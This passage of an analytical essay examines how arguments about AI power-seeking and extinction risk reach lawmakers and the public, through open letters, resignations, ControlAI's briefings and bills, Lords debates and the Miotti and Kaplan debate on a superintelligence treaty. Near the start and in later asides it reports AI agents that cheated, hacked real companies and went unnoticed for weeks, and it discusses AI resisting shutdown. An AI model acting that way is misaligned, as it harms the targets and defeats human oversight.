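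For that reason the OpenAI incident is good evidence for the claim that agents with ordinary goals will seek access, information and allies to achieve them. Staff also noticed nothing for weeks, which lends some support to the alignment step, since it shows that a system can look acceptable to the people running it while doing something they would stop. The incident does not test orthogonality, because the cheating can be explained without an unusual final goal. It also does not test the claim that agents would go as far as disempowering humanity, which would have required them to keep acquiring power long after they had their answers. The Meta incident supports less. It shows that a model could damage a real company when it had the opportunity, and that people can easily provide one.

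By contrast, Anthropic reported that its latest model stopped pursuing its target after recognising that it had reached the real internet. If other tests confirm this, it is evidence that developers can train the restraint that Carlsmith thought would be difficult. That restraint would still depend on the model recognising when a target is real, and a model that mistook a live system for a test could do a great deal of harm.

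## How the premises reach lawmakers, courts and the public

Few legislators will read Carlsmith's report or Turner's theorem. Most encounter the claims about misaligned AI in a much shorter form, such as a letter signed by famous people, news of a resignation or a visit from a campaigner. These shorter versions usually include the conclusion and the experts' names but omit the reasoning behind the conclusion.

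### The open letter of October 2025

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon signed the call, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

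The signatories offered no argument and no probability, and they had different reasons for signing. Hardin (2026), the institute's spokesman, lists lost jobs, lost freedoms, threats to national security and possible extinction in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Stuart Russell told the institute that the statement only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense". Zvi writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have written a different statement.

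The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures, and the count later passed 100,000. This is good evidence that many people support the demand, but it is hardly evidence for instrumental convergence, because someone who signed out of worry about jobs could reject that premise.

The institute also published a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Based on the second figure, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the 95% could include people who dislike unregulated development but still want their own country to develop superintelligence first, as well as people with no opinion.

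### Warnings from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on early model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 125 million views.

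Coxon was more careful in interviews. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He had left before any of his shares vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate how powerful Anthropic's technology might become.

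The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" have one. According to Common Dreams, his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

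Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is better evidence than the probability. He runs the work in question, so he would know whether a plan existed. The probability is a personal estimate, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions to check it against. People who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to become alignment researchers, so alignment researchers' average estimate may be higher than that of equally well-informed people in other jobs.

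Both warnings changed as others repeated them. Stanciuc wrote that Anthropic "is not on a path" to finding a plan, a slightly stronger claim than Hubinger's. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) reproduced the post in full, but also summarised it, without a number, as a belief that AI could "kill all humans" in the next decade.

The demand changed more. Coxon had called for more coordination between companies and suggested that a temporary pause in improving models might be necessary. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published the following week, Miotti used the resignation to argue for a worldwide ban and added that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Coxon's testimony gives some support to the claim that people inside the companies are frightened, but it doesn't help to choose between a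 pause and a ban.

### ControlAI's briefings and its draft bill

ControlAI, a nonprofit run by Andrea Miotti, tries to prevent the development of superintelligence. In late 2024 it began contacting British parliamentarians without any inside connections. By February 2026 one of its advisers, García Martínez, had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians and the rest to their staff. She describes the campaign in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By May, 125 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies had signed ControlAI's campaign statement, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

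The statement opens with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A politician can agree that they said this without deciding whether they were right. The statement then predicts, without qualification, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a modest demand for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which the Labour Party had already promised.

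García Martínez says that the conversations later turned to prohibition, so the 125 signatories don't necessarily all support a ban. Some may not accept the central premise either. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Baroness Kidron as a supporter. In a House of Lords debate on January 8, 2026, Kidron argued that AI will evade human control because people have designed systems in which nobody is responsible and nobody can intervene in time, not "because it suddenly becomes clever" (Hansard, 2026).

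ControlAI also drafts legislation. With help from parliamentary lawyers, it wrote a full bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. In March 2026 it worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. On September 8, the day Coxon resigned, Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence, according to MLex (2026). Within three days, more than 70 parliamentarians had urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it.

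In the United States, ControlAI has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and Miotti says it has shared a draft bill with offices in both parties. This is not unusual, since trade associations also give legislators draft text, and a busy legislator may welcome it. But an advocate who drafts a bill can put a contested premise into a definition before any legislator has thought about it.

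### The Pro-Human Declaration and the November lawsuit

Members of a coalition need to agree on demands more than on premises. In September 2026 Scripps News reported on a "pro-human assembly" in Washington convened by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. Bannon and Bernie Sanders took part. Organisers said more than a million people had signed the resulting Pro-Human Declaration. Its principles range from telling people when they are dealing with an AI system to keeping AI under meaningful human control. People can support the first without holding any theory of power-seeking, and the second appeals both to those who fear rogue AI and to those who fear AI's owners.

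Aguirre's own demand is stricter. He wants developers to show "before you build" a system that they can control it, and to show this to someone with the power to refuse. Scripps summarised this as a check before deployment, which is a different policy, because even before deployment a dangerous model could do damage inside the company that trained it. Aguirre also said that rogue agents had hacked into another company without their developer knowing "for months". In the Hugging Face case, The Washington Post had reported that the developer was unaware for weeks.

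On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

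A chief executive's warning can be good evidence that a company believed in a danger and carried on, but it is much weaker evidence that the danger is real. A judge asked to halt an industry will probably want to know how likely and how imminent the harm is. Citing candid warnings in lawsuits could also backfire if company lawyers then advise executives to stop giving them, because legislators would lose one of their few sources of inside information.

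### One claim in five versions

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the January 8 debate and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, spoke in a second debate on January 29, on whether the government would propose an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Both peers used a version of the claim that capable AI will seek power and resist shutdown. So did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a statement to the US Senate. The table compares their versions with Carlsmith's.

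| Version | The claim | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's paper | By default, expect such a system to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. | The system plans strategically and its objectives are partly wrong. | A rough figure for each step of the argument |
| Bourgon | A loss of control "will result". | People build smarter-than-human AI with roughly today's understanding. | None |
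| ControlAI's campaign statement | Superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. | None | None |
| Strasburger, in Hansard | A superintelligent system learns that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help it, and acquires them. | Offered as one possible route to disaster | 5% to 20% for an existential catastrophe |
| Fairfax, in Hansard | AI systems "would not allow us to pull the plug out". | They are more intelligent than people. | 10% to 25% for AI "destroying humanity" |

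These versions show what tends to get left out of the argument, though the only documented link among them is between ControlAI and Fairfax. Carlsmith's version depends heavily on faulty objectives and allows that a system with good objectives might let people switch it off. Fairfax's version requires only greater intelligence. It leaves out the dispute about how well training instils values, and Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity.

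Fairfax does give a probability, but it is for a different event. He attributed the 10% to 25% figure to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for volunteers who lobby Congress, attributes the same range to Amodei as the chance of "civilizational catastrophe". A collapse that left millions of survivors would be such a catastrophe, but it would not destroy humanity. A companion *Cheat Sheet* lists the figure under "key stats to drop", and people who quote it in conversation are likely to leave out what it measures.

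Peers had a more careful version available in the House of Lords Library briefing for the January 8 debate. It explained that experts agree current systems can't undermine human control, and that future systems with abilities such as deception might "theoretically" do so. Time was probably part of the problem, because each speaker in the second debate had only about four minutes, too little to explain six conditional steps.

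Some simplification is harmless. If the demand is for companies to publish their safety tests, it matters little whether the speaker said "might" or "would". But Strasburger went on to call a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope". Listeners need the missing conditions to judge that conclusion, because those conditions determine whether better training or supervision could work instead.

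The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety went through a similar change. Its signatories called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside" risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) restated this as a warning that AI poses a risk of extinction "on par with" them. The original is about what deserves attention, and someone can prioritize a danger because it would be terrible while thinking it much less likely than a pandemic.

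Other legislators kept the qualifications. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, the Labour peer who had asked for the second debate, described the October 2025 letter with both of its conditions. ControlAI's own staff were less careful. García Martínez supports a prohibition "given that superintelligence cannot be developed safely or controllably", treating this as settled though the letter made it a matter for future scientific consensus.

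### Money and access

Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, UK ministers had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI organisations, and roughly one with ControlAI. The figures come from official disclosures that lgonza and a co-author collected. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the department responsible for technology, while all non-industry groups together had 28.

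This comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance. ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, and ministers have other reasons to meet AI companies, such as investment and data centres. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and a conflict of interest, since its authors belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found. Even so, a difference in strategy can't easily account for a ratio of 530 to 1.

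The American figures are less precise. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Amazon, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, employed 126 of them, and OpenAI employed 18. She also cites plans by technology companies and investors to put up to $200 million into two super PACs, campaign funds that may raise and spend unlimited sums, before the 2026 midterm elections. The aim was to unseat politicians who did not support AI development strongly enough. A fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million.

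Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying effort. ControlAI is small by comparison. It had 9 to 15 employees in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on the UK Parliament. Its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

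This is not simply a contest between industry and safety campaigners. Anthropic is an AI company, and its donation is several times smaller than its rivals' fund but much larger than anything ControlAI could afford. On September 9, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were both commenting on a Senate draft that the public had not seen. No one can tell from spending figures or meeting counts whose wording survived that process.

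### Which messages move people

In a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab tested how reading about different harms from AI affected people's willingness to act. On the trial's index, the message about environmental harm scored 100, the one about job losses 58 and the one about human extinction 14, the lowest score. These scores compare the messages with each other and aren't percentages of people willing to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

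Critics often worry that campaigns about extinction distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is fairly strong evidence that such messages don't distract individual readers, but they could still distract legislatures, which have limited time and can pass only so many bills.

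ControlAI's results look quite different from those of the British trial. Staff and MPs who saw its statement early on predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but about half of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed went on to support the statement. The two results do not really conflict, because a private meeting lasts longer than reading a survey text, and it is fairly easy to sign a statement that respected colleagues have already signed. The lawmakers also chose to accept the meeting, so they were probably more sympathetic than average.

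Neither trial involved officials. ControlAI could have run one that did with little extra effort, because it set out to contact every member of Parliament anyway. It could have chosen at random which members to invite first, then compared what they said and signed with what the members it had not yet contacted said and signed.

### How to show that an argument changed a policy

Political scientists who use process tracing break an argument's supposed influence into steps, from the first contact to the final decision, and look for evidence at each step that would be surprising if the argument had made no difference.

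Dated drafts are the best evidence that a campaigner influenced a bill. If a clause appears a week after a meeting, in words the campaigner had already written, it very likely came from the campaigner. When the drafts are private, shared wording is the next best evidence, provided that the phrase is unusual and the researcher checks whether both sides took it from somewhere else. Public testimony and interviews can show what an official found persuasive, but campaigners like to claim credit and politicians like to seem independent, so it helps to interview opponents and civil servants as well. The researcher should also check whether similar places adopted the same policy without anyone making the argument there. If they did, the argument probably wasn't needed.

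ControlAI (2026) claims that its work led to the two Lords debates. There is good evidence that it shaped the speeches. Fairfax, Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked it for its support, and Baroness Ritchie credited its briefings. Shared wording is further evidence. On January 29 Foster described superintelligent systems as "compromising our national security and upending international stability". In March, the amendment that ControlAI worked on with Sobel defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Ritchie and the LabourList article also quoted the same sentence from an OpenAI blog post, a few weeks apart.

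The debates might have happened without ControlAI. Fairfax said he had been interested in the subject since his twenties and had spoken on it two years earlier. He framed the January question around a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. García Martínez herself names other causes of the growing interest, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. ControlAI probably made the debates better attended and more focused on extinction.

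The case for influence on Sobel's bill is much stronger, since ControlAI wrote the bill. MLex reported on September 7 that Sobel would present it the next day, so Coxon's resignation can't have prompted it, although the resignation may well have brought in some of the 70 or more parliamentarians who backed the bill afterwards. The July incidents may explain the bill's timing, but they can't explain Sobel's partnership with ControlAI, because the two were already working together in March. However, this is influence over the text of a bill without government support, and such bills rarely become law.

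lgonza and a co-author tried a comparison. They set ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months beside eight other British campaigns, including Zero Hour, which took about five and a half years to gather 246 supporters for a climate and nature bill. ControlAI was indeed fast. However, the other campaigns concerned different issues and asked for different commitments, so the comparison says little about what Parliament would have done without ControlAI. Friends of the Earth's climate campaign, which began in 2005, is a useful reminder of the difference between signatures and results. It got 412 MPs to sign a motion, and a binding climate law followed in 2008.

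In America, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Representative Ted Lieu's office, presents his bill as a response to recent incidents and lists ControlAI among several groups that support it. An endorsement shows only that a group likes a bill, though it is easy to mistake for influence. Since ControlAI had promoted a similar power in Britain months earlier, a researcher would want to see the drafts before ruling out a larger role.

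The broadest published claim comes from critics of the argument. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), all three affiliated with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, assert that talk of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy decisions and locking politics into a certain path. They give four main examples:

- Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a 2023 speech. This is shared wording of the best kind, and it shows that the Center for AI Safety's statement reached her. It doesn't show that any European rule changed as a result.
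- Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice. Bengio is also the world's most cited AI scientist, which would be reason enough to appoint him.
- The Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047 in California. That is strong evidence of influence on the text, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.
- Elon Musk allied himself with Trump, and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have close ties to Vice President JD Vance. Bareis and colleagues think these links helped to move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking.

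The last example is the weakest. Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and Andreessen's firm is aligned with a fund that campaigns against politicians who want to restrain AI. Vance did tell companies that are "building Frankenstein" to stop, as Miotti reports, but one remark does not amount to an agenda.

All four examples come from the paper's introduction. The research itself is a review of 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk, in which Bareis and colleagues found many bold and poorly supported claims. That finding is relevant to the quality of the academic debate, but a review of journal articles can't show what influenced legislators. Bareis and colleagues also say that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate on existential risk.

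### Governments that heard the argument and refused

Britain is the most informative case because its government heard the argument repeatedly and in detail. At the end of the January 29 debate, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, offered no moratorium and argued that the country would be safest if it led in developing and using AI. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) also reported her argument.

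Several peers who opposed a moratorium didn't dispute the danger. Lord Markham, a Conservative, accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10% and called that significant, but he objected that a one-sided moratorium would leave AI development to North Korea or al-Qaeda. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but impossible while Trump was president. More evidence for the contested premise about misalignment might not have changed these peers' minds, because they objected on other grounds.

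*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September the government declined to back Sobel's bill but left room for narrower measures. Three days later the government also rejected the proposed kill switch. A spokesperson told LBC that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. By then Coxon and Hubinger had given their warnings, and dozens of parliamentarians had asked for a ban.

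Burnham changed his tone on AI before he changed his policy. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported him as saying that the UK's AI Security Institute believes, but "is not certain", that AI could outpace people's ability to control it on the current course. Many others had dropped those qualifications. He asked for an international agreement to keep humans in control, but did not ask for a ban.

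10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes this view to Burnham's conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, under his predecessor, and may have made the office more receptive to the view. However, the official account gives ControlAI no role, and a cyberattack using AI tools, which had disrupted a large government department only days earlier, may also have influenced him. The institute's letter to Burnham, earlier drafts of his remarks and interviews with his advisers could help show whether ControlAI's briefing had an effect.

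## Reconstructing the arguments for and against a demand

Speeches and campaign statements tend to leave out conditions that an argument needs, so it is best to work from the fullest version its author has published. The analyst starts with the demand, writing down who would have to do what, to which systems and for how long. The next step is to list the premises the author states, then add whatever else has to be true for the conclusion to follow, marked as unstated. Finally, the analyst labels each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

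These labels come from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) and indicate what kind of work could settle a dispute. Anyone can look up a fact. Researchers can test a claim about causes, and we can check a forecast later. Two people who mean different things by a word need to agree on a definition. If people want different things, more evidence probably won't help, and they will have to bargain or vote.

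It is easy to be unfair when supplying an unstated premise, so the rule is to add the weakest claim that still leads to the conclusion. Suppose a councillor says that a bridge should close because it is eighty years old. The argument needs something like the premise that bridges of this type become unsafe at about that age, and that the danger outweighs the inconvenience of closing one. It doesn't need the stronger premise that every old bridge collapses, so a critic who refutes that premise hasn't refuted the councillor's argument.

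### Andrea Miotti's case for a treaty

In the summer of 2026, the online magazine Persuasion published an article by Miotti, the head of ControlAI, calling for an international prohibition on developing superintelligence. Under his proposal, the United States would ban development at home and seek an agreement committing other countries to do the same. Members of the agreement could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against any non-member that tried to build superintelligence. Miotti sets no end date for the prohibition. His argument can be written as twelve premises.

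| No. | Premise | Stated? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence is AI that is vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions. | Yes | Definition |
| 2 | Leading AI companies are trying to build it. | Yes | Fact |
| 3 | They will succeed fairly soon unless someone stops them. | No | Forecast |
| 4 | Research into understanding and controlling AI is falling behind AI's capabilities. | Yes | Fact |
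| 5 | No method of keeping control will be ready in time. | Yes | Forecast |
| 6 | A superintelligence that people didn't control might well kill or permanently disempower them. | Yes | Cause |
| 7 | Without government action, one developer's caution would not stop the others. | Yes | Cause |
| 8 | Governments could detect violations, because advanced AI needs scarce chips and huge data centres. | Yes | Cause |
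| 9 | Officials could tell work towards superintelligence from other work on AI. | No | Definition |
| 10 | Enough countries would comply, since none has an interest in anyone's building superintelligence. | Yes | Forecast |
| 11 | Milder measures, such as testing before release, would not reduce the danger enough. | Yes | Cause |
| 12 | Avoiding the danger is worth the benefits forgone. | No | Value |

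The table leaves out the most alarming fact in the article because the argument for the treaty is no weaker without it. Miotti opens with Mythos, an Anthropic model that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, broke into almost all "our classified systems" within hours. But he then says the threat he has in mind is much worse than cyberweapons.

Premise 1 defines superintelligence as fully autonomous, so people by definition don't control it, and Miotti doesn't have to show that they would lose control. But a company could build a system far more capable than people that still took orders, and the treaty wouldn't cover it. Miotti presumably wants to ban that system too. To do so, he would have to define superintelligence by its abilities alone, and his argument about control would then depend entirely on premise 5, the forecast that no method will be ready in time.

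Miotti supports that forecast by explaining that engineers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line. He also cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside these systems. This is decent evidence that developers can't currently guarantee how a system will behave, but weaker evidence that they couldn't control one, since people control many things, such as horses, without understanding their inner workings.

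Miotti never explains why an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm people. He says that it would pursue its own objectives, then cites Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who warn of extinction. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence. Miotti doesn't need the strong version that Thorstad criticises, in which a wide range of agents would disempower humanity. A substantial chance that one of the first superintelligences would do so is enough to argue for a treaty, though a one-in-a-million chance probably isn't. He doesn't estimate the chance himself.

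Two of Miotti's claims also count against a permanent ban. The first, that no method of control is in sight, supports a ban only until someone finds one, as the open letter of October 2025 proposed. The second is that better algorithms and chips could, within a few years, let people build superintelligence with too few resources for anyone to notice. He offers this as a reason to hurry, but it also means that a treaty enforced by monitoring chips and data centres would gradually stop working unless it also restricted research on algorithms. Such a treaty would mostly delay superintelligence, which may still be well worth doing.

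To show that a treaty is feasible, Miotti points out that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, but several countries have built them since then. By his own account, a treaty on superintelligence would fail as soon as one country built it, so the spread of nuclear weapons is the better comparison, and it is less encouraging.

### Jerry Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, replied in July with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He says the case for a ban rests on three "pillars": that intelligence can be measured and compared between people and machines, that AI will improve itself without limit, and that it will develop goals of its own.

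Miotti doesn't need the first two. Kaplan argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than like height. That may be right, but Miotti's argument is about what a system can do, such as overpower an army, and doesn't depend on measuring its intelligence. His article also doesn't mention unlimited self-improvement. Kaplan gives the example of a programmer who cuts a browser's loading time from ten seconds a page to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but can never make it deliver a page before the user asks for it. Improvement does have limits, but the example doesn't show whether AI's limits lie below the level Miotti fears or far above it.

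Kaplan's argument about goals does address Miotti's case. He says that computers have no intentions beyond their instructions, and that a superintelligent one would sit waiting for input. As evidence, he points out that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face finished their task and reported the results instead of running off to enjoy their freedom. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI to wake up and want things, but a poor one to someone worried about loss of control, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Kaplan also says that an AI that fails to carry out its owner's intentions has a "bug". Most people in this debate would call that misalignment, and a bug in a system able to overpower armies is roughly what Miotti fears.

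Kaplan's practical objections are better. He argues that no test distinguishes superintelligent systems from current ones, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't, which directly challenges premise 9. He also points out that a data centre in a satellite photograph could be streaming films or processing Amazon orders. Miotti partly answers this by also proposing to monitor the supply of chips, which depends on one manufacturer in Taiwan, one maker of lithography machines in the Netherlands and mostly one American designer. Kaplan doesn't discuss this proposal. But the chips have many uses too, so inspectors would probably still have to go inside the buildings.

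He also argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, for example by designing vaccines or helping to deflect an asteroid. This challenges premise 12, which Miotti doesn't defend. But most of the benefits Kaplan describes in detail, such as safer cars and faster research at Stanford, come from existing systems, which a ban on superintelligence alone wouldn't affect. They count against the treaty only if officials couldn't distinguish superintelligence from other advanced AI, so that the ban spread to all of it. Much of the objection about benefits therefore depends on the one about definitions.

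Kaplan also makes a substantial demand. He wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems, and he wants rules on what people may do with AI. He supports this by comparing AI to cars, which society accepts even though they kill over a million people a year. The comparison depends on the unstated premise that AI disasters would resemble car crashes, in that each is small and people can learn from it. He also says that benevolent AI is the protection against malevolent AI, where he assumes that defenders will keep up with attackers. Miotti would deny both premises, so their deepest disagreement is about whether people could recover from a serious mistake with very capable AI, which neither argues at length.

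### Reconstructing arguments with language models

Koçak and colleagues automated this kind of analysis. They used nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, separately summarised each guest's views on AI's risks and effects and broke them down into conclusions and premises. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced the final one.

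This gave 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each, and 76% of them depended on at least one unstated premise. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out 43% of their value judgements, 40% of their definitions and about a third of their causal claims. It therefore makes sense to look for those three types first when reconstructing an argument. They account for two of the three unstated premises in Miotti's article. The exact percentages depend on how readily the models added unstated premises, since they treated every speaker as trying to be coherent.

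The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs. They counted a pair as contradictory only if one person couldn't hold both conclusions. 82% of the pairs were contradictory, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for conclusions about human relationships. Optimists and pessimists about AI companions, for example, can often both be right because they are talking about different things.

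For each contradictory pair, the models listed the points of conflict and classified each disagreement as root or derived. A disagreement was derived if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and root otherwise.

One pair sets Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the danger overstated, against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which they classed as roots:

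- LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and Yampolskiy doesn't.
- LeCun thinks that good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, whereas Yampolskiy thinks that an existential disaster would leave no second chance.
- LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy doubts that this record applies to disasters nobody can recover from.

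The models classified the other four as derived from the disagreement about gradual progress. One of them is whether AI safety is more like improving a jet engine, as LeCun says, or building a perpetual motion machine, as Yampolskiy says.

I would not trust the root test here.

Yampolskiy also argues that no verification method can guarantee the behaviour of a system that modifies itself. He could still hold that view if he came to agree that progress will be gradual, so at least one of the "derived" disagreements looks like a root disagreement. The two conclusions also may not contradict each other, since an aircraft engineer could reasonably say both that the risks of flying are manageable and that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

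Across all the contradictory pairs on existential risk, claims about causes made up 40% of root disagreements but only 29% of premises, and forecasts made up 26% of root disagreements but only 11% of premises. Facts made up 19% of root disagreements and 39% of premises, while value judgements made up 11% of root disagreements. Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two sides rarely disagree about current facts. That is a little too strong, since facts account for almost one in five root disagreements, but causes and forecasts clearly matter more.

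To check the method, two doctoral students themselves extracted arguments from thirty of the summaries, then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025 at least one of them had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and both found arguments that the models had missed. After revisions to the method, they accepted 196 of 200 chains from the same thirty summaries without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence for the extraction of premises, but it doesn't support the 82% figure or the classification of roots. Those came from later stages, where the published checks mainly measure how far the models agreed with one another.

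Fridman chose the podcast guests, so the counts can't show how common a view is among experts, let alone legislators. People may also reason differently in private. The most important limit for judging demands is that the guests mainly discussed how dangerous AI is. Justifying a ban also requires deciding how much benefit to give up for safety, so value judgements probably play a larger part in policy disputes than in these interviews.

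### Whether discussion and reading change minds

Koçak and colleagues compared podcast guests who had mostly never debated each other. The Forecasting Research Institute had brought opponents together in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in March 2024. Eleven participants, including nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events), were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven were experts worried about that risk, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

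The sceptics and the worried experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments hadn't caused even these changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they still disagreed.

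The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair. This average weights each possible answer by how likely participants thought it was, so a surprising answer could change someone's view much more.

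The groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. They differed greatly on when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried group. These are forecasts and claims about causes, as in the podcast interviews.

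However, the participants also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Koçak and colleagues' five labels don't include one for this kind of disagreement. When reconstructing an argument, it therefore helps to note beside each contested premise what each side would accept as evidence for it. The incidents of 2026 are closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023.

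The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have repeated the collaboration. The closest thing to a follow-up is its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which evaluates forecasts from an earlier exercise with 169 participants in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025, which gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100.

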